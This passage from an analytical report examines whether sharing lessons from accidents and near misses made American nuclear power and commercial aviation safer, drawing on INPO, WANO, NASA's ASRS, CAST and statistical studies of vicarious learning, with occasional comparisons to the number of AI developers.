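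INPO reports that main generator failures that interrupted power production or lengthened an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003, and that the emergency shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to about five. In 2004 the industry started sending teams of specialists to plants to review their generators. It stopped the visits once performance improved, but in 2016 INPO had to start monitoring generators again because problems with their supporting systems had increased.

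### How WANO extended the system worldwide

WANO does for the world's operators roughly what INPO does for American ones. It has regional centres in Atlanta (run by INPO), Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes two main kinds of report. One makes recommendations that WANO expects every member to carry out, and peer review teams check the results. The other analyses an event in depth and leaves members to apply whatever is relevant.

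WANO's peer reviews became more frequent and broader after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Before then, a plant could go six years between reviews, and reviewers concentrated on how the staff ran the plant. WANO's members agreed to shorten the interval to four years, with a follow-up in between. They extended the reviews to emergency preparedness, severe accident management, used fuel storage and some aspects of design. They also agreed to reviews of each operator's head office, and of every new reactor before it starts up.

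Sharing across borders is still harder than sharing within one country. INPO says that American export controls have reduced how much information it can share with WANO in recent years. According to Gallier, Russia's war in Ukraine led several utilities to move from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris one, which suddenly had many more plants to look after. INPO has been helping WANO adopt the kind of continuous monitoring that INPO introduced for its own members in 2014.

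WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically collected the lessons from pre-start-up reviews of new reactors, so new operators preparing for their first review couldn't easily find them. These operators have the least experience of their own and should gain the most from other operators' experience.

### Did American reactors become safer?

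The most common measure is the number of scrams, or rapid emergency shutdowns. A reactor scrams automatically when its instruments detect a possible problem, so fewer scrams suggest fewer problems. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) gives the industry's figures up to 1995. The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* covers the ten years to 2008, and INPO's account gives the latest figure for capability factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant can produce.

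| Measure, US reactors | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic scrams | 1980 | Almost 90% lower in 1995 |
| Automatic scrams per reactor | 0.64 in 1999 | 0.29 in 2008 |
| Activations of safety systems per reactor | 0.29 in 1999 | 0.14 in 2008 |
| Median capability factor | 82.6% in 1995 | Above 93% in 2024 |

The NRC adds that the average number of significant events at American reactors has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

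The fall of almost 90% in scrams is more than the 75% needed to offset growth from 5 developers to 20. If serious nuclear accidents became rarer in the same proportion, and if sharing was the reason, then sharing could offset nearly a tenfold increase in numbers.

The later figures overstate the improvement because 2008 was an unusually good year. Between 1999–2003 and 2004–2008, average automatic scrams per reactor fell by 27%, not 55%, and average activations of safety systems fell by only 10%. The NRC had already noticed in 1989 that most of its indicators were levelling off, although automatic scrams were still falling. We would expect this levelling off if operators corrected the most frequent faults early.

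By 2005, the typical plant had little room left to reduce unplanned automatic scrams. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Energy Industry Maintains Near-Record Levels of Safety and Operating Performance* reports that, on WANO's indicators, the median plant had none that year, for the eighth time in nine years. Progress since then has been uneven. INPO says that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. It also wants to halve by 2030 the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. In January 2025 it called this goal challenging, but a year later its executive Jeff Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. These statements could both be true if the remaining cuts are the hard ones, but outsiders don't have the data to check.

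Counts of automatic scrams also leave out manual scrams, which operators start by hand. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a trade website, lists 779 scrams since 2011, of which 315 were manual. An operator who expects an automatic scram can sometimes shut the reactor down first, which lowers the automatic count without making the plant more reliable.

A larger difficulty is that a scram is a reactor shutdown, not an accident, and usually means a safety system worked as intended. Scrams also cost the plant money because the reactor stops producing electricity, so operators have a strong reason to prevent them whether or not they care about rare disasters.

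Serious accidents are too rare to show whether sharing lessons made reactors safer. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and have run for roughly 4,500 since without an accident as bad. If the accident rate never changed, and one such accident happened in those 4,900 reactor-years, the chance that it would come in the first 400 is about 8%. This is weak evidence that the rate fell, and it is weaker than the 8% suggests because we chose to divide the record at 1979 only after knowing the accident happened then.

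### Was sharing the reason?

INPO opened while much else about American nuclear safety was changing. The NRC credits its own reforms for making plants safer, including stationing at least two inspectors at every plant, requiring immediate notice of serious events and focusing on the greatest risks. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and risk-based regulation together. Every operator belonged to INPO and was regulated by the NRC, so no American plants had one without the other for comparison.

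*Learning by Accident?* (1996), by the economists Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, found that the risk of an unplanned outage at American plants fell after Three Mile Island. This supports the idea that operators learned from an accident at somebody else's plant. But a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they learned through INPO, because the NRC required changes, or because the accident frightened them.

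Regulation and sharing are also hard to separate in principle. After Three Mile Island, several NRC offices began reviewing reports from the plants, and according to the NRC, one of them published regular studies of precursors to severe accidents. NRC inspectors also look at how each plant uses lessons from elsewhere. If a plant corrects a fault because the NRC warned it about an incident at another plant, the regulator gets the credit rather than INPO, but the plant has still learned from someone else's incident. The effect of better equipment is hard to separate from sharing too. A plant that replaces a leaking component has fewer shutdowns afterwards, but it may have replaced it because of leaks at other plants.

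The effect of the plants' own experience is easier to assess. Between 1980 and 1995, the average age of an American reactor roughly tripled. With the learning exponents of 0.3 to 0.6 that engineers usually measure, tripling a plant's experience would cut its failure rate by 28% to 48%, but scrams fell by almost 90%. Unless experience reduces failures much faster in nuclear plants than in other machinery, something else also contributed to the decline.

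Market restructuring came too late to explain most of the decline. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The industry had reported its 90% fall in scrams before those sales began. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to keep reactors running, because they lose money whenever one stops. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures, so restructuring may have contributed to the later, smaller gains.

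INPO offers more direct evidence of its own effect. In 2016, for example, when operator mistakes were increasing, it issued a mandatory report and sent teams to more than 20 plants over the next two years, and it says performance then improved. But INPO steps in when results are unusually bad, and unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. Automatic scrams per reactor rose from 0.44 in 2002 to 0.75 in 2003, then fell to 0.56 a year later, so any programme that started in 2003 would have looked successful even if it had no effect.

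A better test may come if the NRC inspects less while INPO carries on as before, because researchers could then see whether performance holds up. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a conference discussion from March, INPO's head said that American plants perform better than any other country's by many objective measures. The NRC's executive director said this long record was a large part of why changes to the agency's oversight of plants had been proposed. The industry will be building new kinds of reactor at the same time, which will complicate any comparison with earlier performance.

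The evidence fits Simpson and colleagues' view that consortia were key, and the mechanism makes sense. But nobody has isolated INPO's share of the improvement, which could be anywhere from a small part to most of it.

### Did the number of operators grow?

Even if sharing caused the whole improvement, the American record could show that sharing offsets growth only if the industry grew. It did grow for a while, from 71 working reactors in 1980 to 112 in 1990, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Several utilities, such as Arizona Public Service and Union Electric, started up their first reactors in that decade. To keep the total number of scrams level, the average rate per reactor would have had to fall by 37%, and it fell by much more.

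This part of the record is the most encouraging for the strong claim that sharing can fully offset growth, but it covers growth of about 50%, not a quadrupling. The newcomers were also unusually well prepared to benefit from sharing. They ran designs similar to everyone else's, belonged to INPO while their plants were still under construction, and had to satisfy the same regulator before they could start operating.

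The American nuclear industry shrank and consolidated after about 1990. The number of reactors fell to about 104 by the 2000s. According to the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, the number of utilities with a stake in a reactor fell from 101 at the end of 1991 to 87 at the end of 1999. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that three companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity, and that deregulation and consolidation were together associated with a 10% increase in operating performance.

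Consolidation makes learning easier. If one company owns ten plants, its managers can order all ten to replace a bad switch without having to persuade a competitor. For most of INPO's history, sharing has worked in an industry where the number of separate organizations was falling. We can infer little from this about an industry where that number is growing and each organization builds its own systems.

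### Two failures after sharing began

Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, came close to a serious accident again in 2002. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. That March, workers discovered that acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, which was more than six inches thick. At the bottom of the hole, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

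The industry had known for years that leaking acid could damage a reactor lid and that the nozzles could crack. Acid had damaged a lid at Turkey Point in Florida in 1987, and in 1988 the NRC asked plants to show that they had programmes for finding such leaks. In 1991 French engineers found a cracked, leaking nozzle at Bugey. In early 2001 workers at Oconee in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of crack, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the agency to let it wait until February 2002. The plant's workers had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns but had not cleaned them all off, so nobody could see the metal underneath.

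An NRC task force later concluded that the damage was preventable, and that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on what had happened elsewhere. The warnings had reached Davis-Besse, unlike those that never reached Three Mile Island. INPO had been inspecting plants for two decades by then, but its checks also missed the problem. In 2003, after several cases of this kind of corrosion, INPO started a programme of special visits to look for it.

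A lesson that might have prevented the Fukushima accident came from a flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in France. On the night of December 27, 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the plant's defences, flooding rooms at two of the four reactors and disabling several safety pumps. The storm also cut some of the plant's connections to the power grid. The reactors shut down safely. France's nuclear safety institute published a report within weeks, and the operator raised the plant's defences and reassessed the flood risk at its other sites.

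More than eleven years later, on March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The tsunami that followed was more than twice as high as the plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for, and it came over the sea wall. The water disabled most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment, much of which was in basements. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

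*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) notes that European operators had strengthened their defences after Blayais, and argues that TEPCO could have avoided a major accident by moving its emergency power supplies to higher ground or making them watertight. TEPCO belonged to WANO, and the events at Blayais were public. But an engineer in Japan could easily have read about a winter storm on a French river and seen nothing that applied to a plant on the Pacific coast. The more general lesson was that one flood can disable a plant's main and backup systems together. Operators may not recognise that they share a fault if it is described too narrowly.

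After Fukushima, the NRC required American plants to acquire emergency equipment, including portable generators, that could keep a reactor cool in a similar disaster. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois wired two of these generators incorrectly after a test in 2023, and the generators were useless for eight months before anyone noticed. The plant had had the same kind of problem before, and its managers thought they had corrected it.

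## How does confidential reporting work in aviation, and what has it achieved?

American airlines, like nuclear operators, began to share lessons systematically after an accident that better sharing might have prevented. Unlike the nuclear system, which starts with companies, the aviation system starts with individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, who report mistakes and close calls to NASA in confidence. Airlines have since added their own reporting programmes, pooled data from their aircraft, and joined manufacturers, unions and the regulator in a group that agrees on fixes. Flying in the United States became much safer over the same period, but it is hard to tell how much reporting contributed.

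### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, strong crosswinds at Washington National Airport made Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 divert to Dulles, in Virginia. The plane was still 44 miles out when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately. He had noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart but decided it applied only to a different route. The controller assumed the crew would follow the chart. Flying in cloud, the plane hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

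Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, describes the incident in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The crew descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, landed safely, and realized their mistake only when they looked at the chart again. They reported it because their airline, which NASA identifies as United, had started an anonymous reporting programme that January and promised not to punish anyone for what they reported.

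United then asked several other pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. The airline concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and employs the country's air traffic controllers. It sent its own pilots a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own, but TWA's pilots never saw the notice.

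United's warning did not reach TWA's pilots, but a United representative did raise the incident with FAA staff at the Dulles tower, and came away believing that controllers would watch future flights on radar when they had time. The US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase. The NTSB found that the FAA had known about the problem for several years, and listed its failure to act among the accident's contributing factors.

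Two of the NTSB's five members dissented. They thought the wording was clear enough, and blamed the controller for not giving an altitude and the pilot for not asking for one. But they noted that other controllers had testified they would have handled the flight similarly. Whichever side was right, the failure was a common one that could have killed passengers on any airline that used the approach.

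Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but it can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that this power would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to run it instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

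### What NASA does with a report

Suppose an airline pilot descends too early because a chart is confusing, then notices the mistake and climbs again. Today she can describe it on an online or paper form, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Anyone else can file a report too, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. Airlines can also forward copies of reports they receive from their employees.

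NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell a routine slip from a new hazard. If they need more detail, they may phone the pilot. They then remove everything that could identify her, send the strip back to her with a time stamp, and keep no copy. If the controller has reported the same event, they combine the two reports into one record. They then destroy the originals. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

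If the chart is wrong, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it. In 2023, NASA passed on a report that pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA agreed to correct the charts. After NASA sent another alert that pilots might not see an X on the pavement in bad weather, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge the X.

Other pilots can learn from the report even if nobody sends an alert. NASA puts the most useful reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly bulletin called CALLBACK. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that the bulletin is read more than 1.5 million times a year and that the database has been searched over 420,000 times since it went online in 2006. If the bulletin and database had existed in October 1974, a TWA pilot could have read about the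 approach to Dulles even if nobody at United had decided to tell TWA.

The system started with about 400 reports a month. It received 106,087 in 2023 and, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), 11,992 in June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed nearly half of the June reports. NASA sent 35 alerts that month, about one for every 340 reports. The lessons in most reports therefore reach other people, if at all, through the database, the bulletin or NASA's research.

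NASA has no power to make anyone act on an alert and, unlike INPO, sends no inspectors to check whether they have.

### What the protection from penalties covers

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for the pilot in the example. First, a federal regulation bars the FAA from using her report against her unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA refers those reports to the authorities with the names still on them.

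Second, the FAA may find out about her mistake in some other way, perhaps from radar. It can then still rule that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rules inadvertently, not deliberately.
- The violation did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her to have committed any other violation in the previous five years.
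- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have done.

The time-stamped strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which probably helps explain why NASA gets so many.

The protection for people who report to NASA has important limits. A ruling that a person broke the rules counts as a violation even if the FAA waives the penalty, so in effect each person can use the waiver only once in five years. The waiver covers only FAA penalties, and controllers come under a separate programme. It does not apply to accidents, so someone whose mistake has hurt people gets no protection by reporting it to NASA. It was also designed for individuals. Airlines disclose their own violations through a different FAA programme, which is closer to what an AI company would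 need.

### Airline programmes and pooled flight data

Reports become anonymous once NASA sends the identification strip back, so nobody can then ask the pilot another question or retrain her. In the late 1990s the FAA began to add programmes that can follow up with reporters. One is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which an airline runs with the FAA and usually with its employees' union. Employees who report to it are largely safe from punishment for honest mistakes.

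FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew that landed on a taxiway instead of the runway in 2017, at an airport with no control tower. The crew reported it through ASAP and talked freely to investigators, who learned that the taxiway lights were the only ones the crew had seen. Water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights. An investigator who knew only that the plane had landed in the wrong place might have blamed the pilots and left the box unrepaired.

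Airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights, a practice called Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA). The recordings can reveal a steep descent or a late turn that the crew didn't notice or chose not to report. Since about 2008, airlines have pooled such data with the FAA's in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system. By 2018 its members included 46 scheduled airlines, and the operators supplying data accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations. Twice a year, safety staff from across the industry meet at a closed forum, InfoShare, to compare problems and solutions. It began with a handful of airlines and later drew more than 800 people.

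Pooling has helped with at least one problem that a single airline could easily have missed. Modern airliners carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Reports from several voluntary programmes showed that pilots thought some of the warnings were false and were starting to ignore the equipment. ASIAS analysts worked out what set off these warnings, the industry agreed on two changes, and reports of false warnings fell.

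### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team agrees on fixes

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, agreed on those changes. US airlines had just had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months that killed 841 people, and a White House commission had called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work, explains its method in the magazine AeroSafety World (2007).

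CAST's first target was the kind of accident that destroyed TWA 514, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. A team took ten well-documented accidents, wrote out the sequence of events in each, and looked for anything that might have interrupted it. The team identified 106 possible measures and scored each on how effective it was likely to be. A second team then assessed whether each measure was practical, given the technology, cost, time and any new regulations it would need.

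A parallel study of approach and landing accidents produced another 192 ideas, and CAST narrowed the two lists to 13 projects. Each project had a plan that set out who would do what, by when and at what cost. By October 2007, after further studies of loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

CAST can't compel anyone either. But each member sends a senior official who can commit the organization, and members are expected to support any project CAST has agreed on. Members can speak frankly because CAST keeps their opinions confidential and doesn't pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission. FAA inspectors also check whether each airline has considered the risks CAST has identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't.

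### How far the risk fell

| Published fall | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (AeroSafety World) | Projects in place by late 2007, judged against accidents from 1987 to 2000 | CAST's estimate of the fatality risk its projects removed |
| 83% (FAA) | 1998 to 2008 | Fatality risk in US commercial aviation |
| 95% (FAA) | The 20 years to 2018 | Deaths per 100 million passengers |

These are large reductions. If each AI developer cut its accident rate by 83%, the total accident rate would stay level even if the number of developers grew almost sixfold. Even a 73% cut would nearly offset growth from 5 developers to 20.

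The 73% is the best documented of the three figures, but it comes from a model, not a count of crashes. CAST weighted each past accident by its severity, then estimated how likely each project would have been to prevent it. For example, if the analysts thought a better warning system would have had a 60% chance of preventing a crash, they counted it as removing 60% of that crash's share of the total risk. Adding up these reductions gives an estimate of how much safer the airlines of the 1990s would have been with the projects in place. The estimate depends on the analysts' judgment, and they were judging their own organization's work.

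The FAA doesn't explain how it arrived at 83%. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) usually counts fatality risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one, whether the plane carried 20 people or 300, and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. By this measure, CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the toll of 65 accidents to US airlines at 13.9 planeloads. A few very bad crashes can make up much of the total, so the choice of years matters. The period from 1998 to 2008 ends just before the February 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, which killed 50 people.

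CAST also began after an unusually bad run of crashes, so the next few years would probably have been better even without it. Its baseline covers more than that bad run, which makes the 73% figure less affected by this than a comparison of two single years would be. A 95% fall over 20 years is too large and persistent to be luck.

### What reporting can take credit for

CAST's early improvements seem to owe more to accident investigators than to voluntary reports, though those reports had some influence. CAST's first studies relied on accident reports, not on confidential reports of near misses. The team that studied runway collisions was the first to use incidents to identify risks. ASIAS began only around 2008, when the 83% fall was already complete, so it can't explain that fall. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 improvements, and only the latest 22 came from ASIAS data.

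The response to TWA 514 is another example. Before NASA opened ASRS, the FAA had already ordered airliners to carry ground-warning equipment by December 1975 and told controllers to give altitude limits in clearances like the one that misled the crew. Flight Safety Foundation lists warning equipment, better communication with controllers and confidential reporting among the changes people called for after the crash. If fewer airliners hit mountains afterwards, the equipment may be the main reason.

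On the other hand, many rules and training methods depended on somebody first noticing a problem. NASA says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also says ASRS was key to developing crew resource management, which trains crews to speak up and use each other's knowledge. As with INPO and the nuclear regulator, there's no obvious way to divide the credit between a rule that prevents a crash and the reports that led to the rule.

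The FAA doesn't try to divide it. It attributes the 83% fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and FAA (2016) uses the same formula. NASA calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented unknowable. Neither agency offers a study that isolates the effect of reporting, and ASRS itself would be very hard to study in this way, because it opened to the whole country at once and left no group without it for comparison. Airlines joined ASAP and began analysing flight data at different times, so researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. But the most careful airlines probably joined first, and would have had fewer accidents anyway. (Statistical studies of whether airlines learn from each other's accidents avoid some of these problems, but they don't measure what confidential reports add.)

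Aviation is also an easy case for incident sharing. Airlines buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, land at the same airports and talk to the same controllers, so they have a very large share of their faults in common. The largest American airlines also merged between 2005 and 2013, much as nuclear operators had consolidated earlier.

### Why reports can't show how often something happens

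ASRS receives nearly 12,000 reports a month, but the number of reports isn't a reliable measure of how common a problem is, because nobody knows what fraction of events people report, and the fraction changes. The count also depends on how much flying there is. It fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. Monthly reports have risen about thirtyfold since 1976, while flying has become far safer.

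A fall in reports can be just as ambiguous. In a reporting programme for charter and business operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The review suggests that better safety and the end of winter weather may explain the fall, but that people may also have become less likely to report problems.

Some kinds of event are also more likely to reach NASA than others. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace knows that the FAA may have seen it on radar, so she has a reason to get her receipt within ten days. She has less to gain from reporting a mistake that nobody else could have noticed, and she can't report one she didn't notice herself. NASA doesn't verify the reports it publishes, so some may be wrong about what happened.

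The airspace around Washington National shows how large the gap between reports and close encounters can be. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided there, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators compared years of reports with tracking data. According to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), the various reporting systems, some of them mandatory, together received a little over 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. One tracking system recorded 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 260 for every report.

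Most of those encounters were probably not dangerous. Another system counted only 5.6 a month with less than 500 feet between the aircraft, though that is still nearly four times as many as people reported. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so the investigators' early estimates conflicted with later ones. Accounts also differ on where the numbers came from. FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 came from a voluntary reporting system. But that works out at 390 a month, the same figure that Price later attributed to tracking data.

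The Army's own reporting system had no reports of near misses around the airport, although nearly half of the helicopters on the route involved had flown above the route's altitude limit at least once.

Voluntary reports of near misses are a good way for an industry to learn, before an accident, that a problem exists and why people run into it. Measuring how often the problem causes dangerous events requires recording events automatically, whether or not anyone reports them.

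### Warnings that did not bring a fix in time

The reports from Washington National had described crowded airspace, helicopters flying too high and controllers covering two positions at once, all of which played a part in the collision. The helicopter route ran directly beneath a path that airliners used to land. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The FAA had also failed to act on recommendations from its own controllers and from helicopter operators.

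NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists this failure to review data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, and poor data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as only a contributing factor. Better sharing would have helped, especially with the Army, which didn't know how often its helicopters came close to airliners. But the FAA, which could have moved the helicopter route, already had enough information to see the danger. The investigators also found that FAA controllers feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Witnesses in the TWA 514 case had said much the same half a century earlier.

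A report that NASA printed in August 2026 is uncomfortably similar. A controller described a small plane crossing the path of a jet on its way to land at Teterboro, New Jersey, wrote that "controllers have been screaming about this for years," and begged for somebody to redesign the approach.

Aviation's safety bodies have reorganized, partly to deal with risks faster. Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team* reports that CAST and the separate teams for private flying, helicopters and drones now belong to a single US Aviation Safety Team (USAST). USAST says it will keep one national registry of safety issues for all these sectors and aims to cut the time it takes to identify and manage a risk.

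The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX are the clearest case of a warning spreading before the problem was fixed. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motor that the software was using and landed safely, but their written report left out the most important details, including how they had regained control. The next day, the software activated again on the same plane with a different crew, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

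This time the warning reached airlines around the world within days. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. In these notices, they told pilots to respond with an existing procedure for a runaway motor but did not mention the new software. Some American pilots filed ASRS reports that month complaining that nobody had told them about it. Boeing started work on a correction, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

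On March 10, 2019, just over four months after the first crash, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots had the warning and at first followed part of the procedure, switching off the motor. But the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the controls by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people.

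In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of an eventual fleet of some 4,800 aircraft, or roughly one every two or three years. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so by that estimate the chance of another crash in four months was only about 1%. The analysts assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would handle the emergency correctly. It is more likely that the estimate was much too low and the warning was a poor substitute for a correction than that the second crash was very bad luck. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of that crash. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, the software compared the readings of two sensors.

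## Do statistical studies find that firms learn from each other's accidents?

Several studies have found that firms become safer after other firms in their industry have accidents. Researchers call improvement from other organizations' experience "vicarious learning." One researcher estimated that a fatal accident at one American coal mine lowered the risk at each of the others by about 3%.

Researchers can't isolate this effect from the histories of American nuclear power and aviation, but they can get somewhat closer by comparing many firms over many years.

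### How researchers measure vicarious learning

The usual method is a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with an outcome. Here the outcome is a firm's accident rate in a given year. A simple version is:

accident rate = c₀ + c₁ × (own past accidents) + c₂ × (other firms' past accidents) + controls

The controls account for other things that may affect safety, such as the firm's size, age and profits. A negative c₁ means that firms tend to become safer after their own accidents, and a negative c₂ means that they tend to become safer after other firms' accidents, which suggests vicarious learning. Suppose an airline averages 4 accidents per 100,000 flights and c₂ is −0.1. One more accident at another airline is then associated with a rate of 3.9, a fall of 2.5%.

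A firm could have heard about the other accident from the news, a regulator, a friend at another company or any other source. The studies described here don't compare firms inside a formal sharing scheme with firms outside it, so c₂ doesn't measure the effect of such a scheme.

### Learning from one's own accidents and from other firms'

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied 20,864 American coal mines, which had 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006. According to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, a mine that had a fatal accident was about 85% less likely to have another over the next two years. Other mines became only 2.5% to 3% less likely to have one.

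An accident elsewhere makes each mine only slightly safer, but the total effect is large because there are thousands of mines. A typical mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so making one mine 85% safer prevents about 0.003 fatal accidents a year. The whole industry had about 39 a year, so making every mine 2.5% to 3% safer prevents about one a year. If these estimates are right, an accident prevents roughly 300 times as many fatal accidents at the other mines combined as at the mine where it happened.

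If each of a year's 39 accidents cut the risk everywhere by 2.5% to 3%, and the effects compounded, together they would cut it by about two thirds. I doubt that mines learn this much from each other. Either the estimate includes improvements that had other causes, or mines learn less from each accident when there are many.

A small industry would learn slowly if each accident cut other firms' accident rates by 3%. Offsetting growth from 5 AI developers to 20 requires a 75% cut, which would take the lessons of about 46 accidents elsewhere. Twenty developers, each with a 1% annual accident rate, would need about 230 years to have that many. A competitor's accident might cut a developer's rate by far more than 3%, especially if both had the same fault. But the developer would still wait years for each lesson unless it could also learn from near misses.

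Airlines seem to learn much less than mines from each accident of their own. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between them. Each additional accident an airline had in one year was associated with 0.07 fewer accidents per 100,000 departures the next year, or about 3% of the average rate. Airlines may learn less because a fatal accident shocks a mine that has never had one, while the nine largest airlines averaged about three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, most of them not deadly.

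Haunschild and Sullivan measured outside experience by the total distance that all airlines had flown, not by the number of other airlines' accidents. As that total grew, accident and incident rates fell at airlines that flew several types of aircraft, but not at those that flew only one or a few.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) tested more directly whether airlines learn from each other's experience, using data on 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after those of other airlines, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near miss incidents*.

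How much a firm learns from others may depend on how close its accident rate is to its target. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied what accidents cost the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to its target, it learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate was far above or below the target, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. If AI developers behave the same way, one whose safety record is close to its target may pay little attention to a competitor's warning.

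### Which firms learn from others

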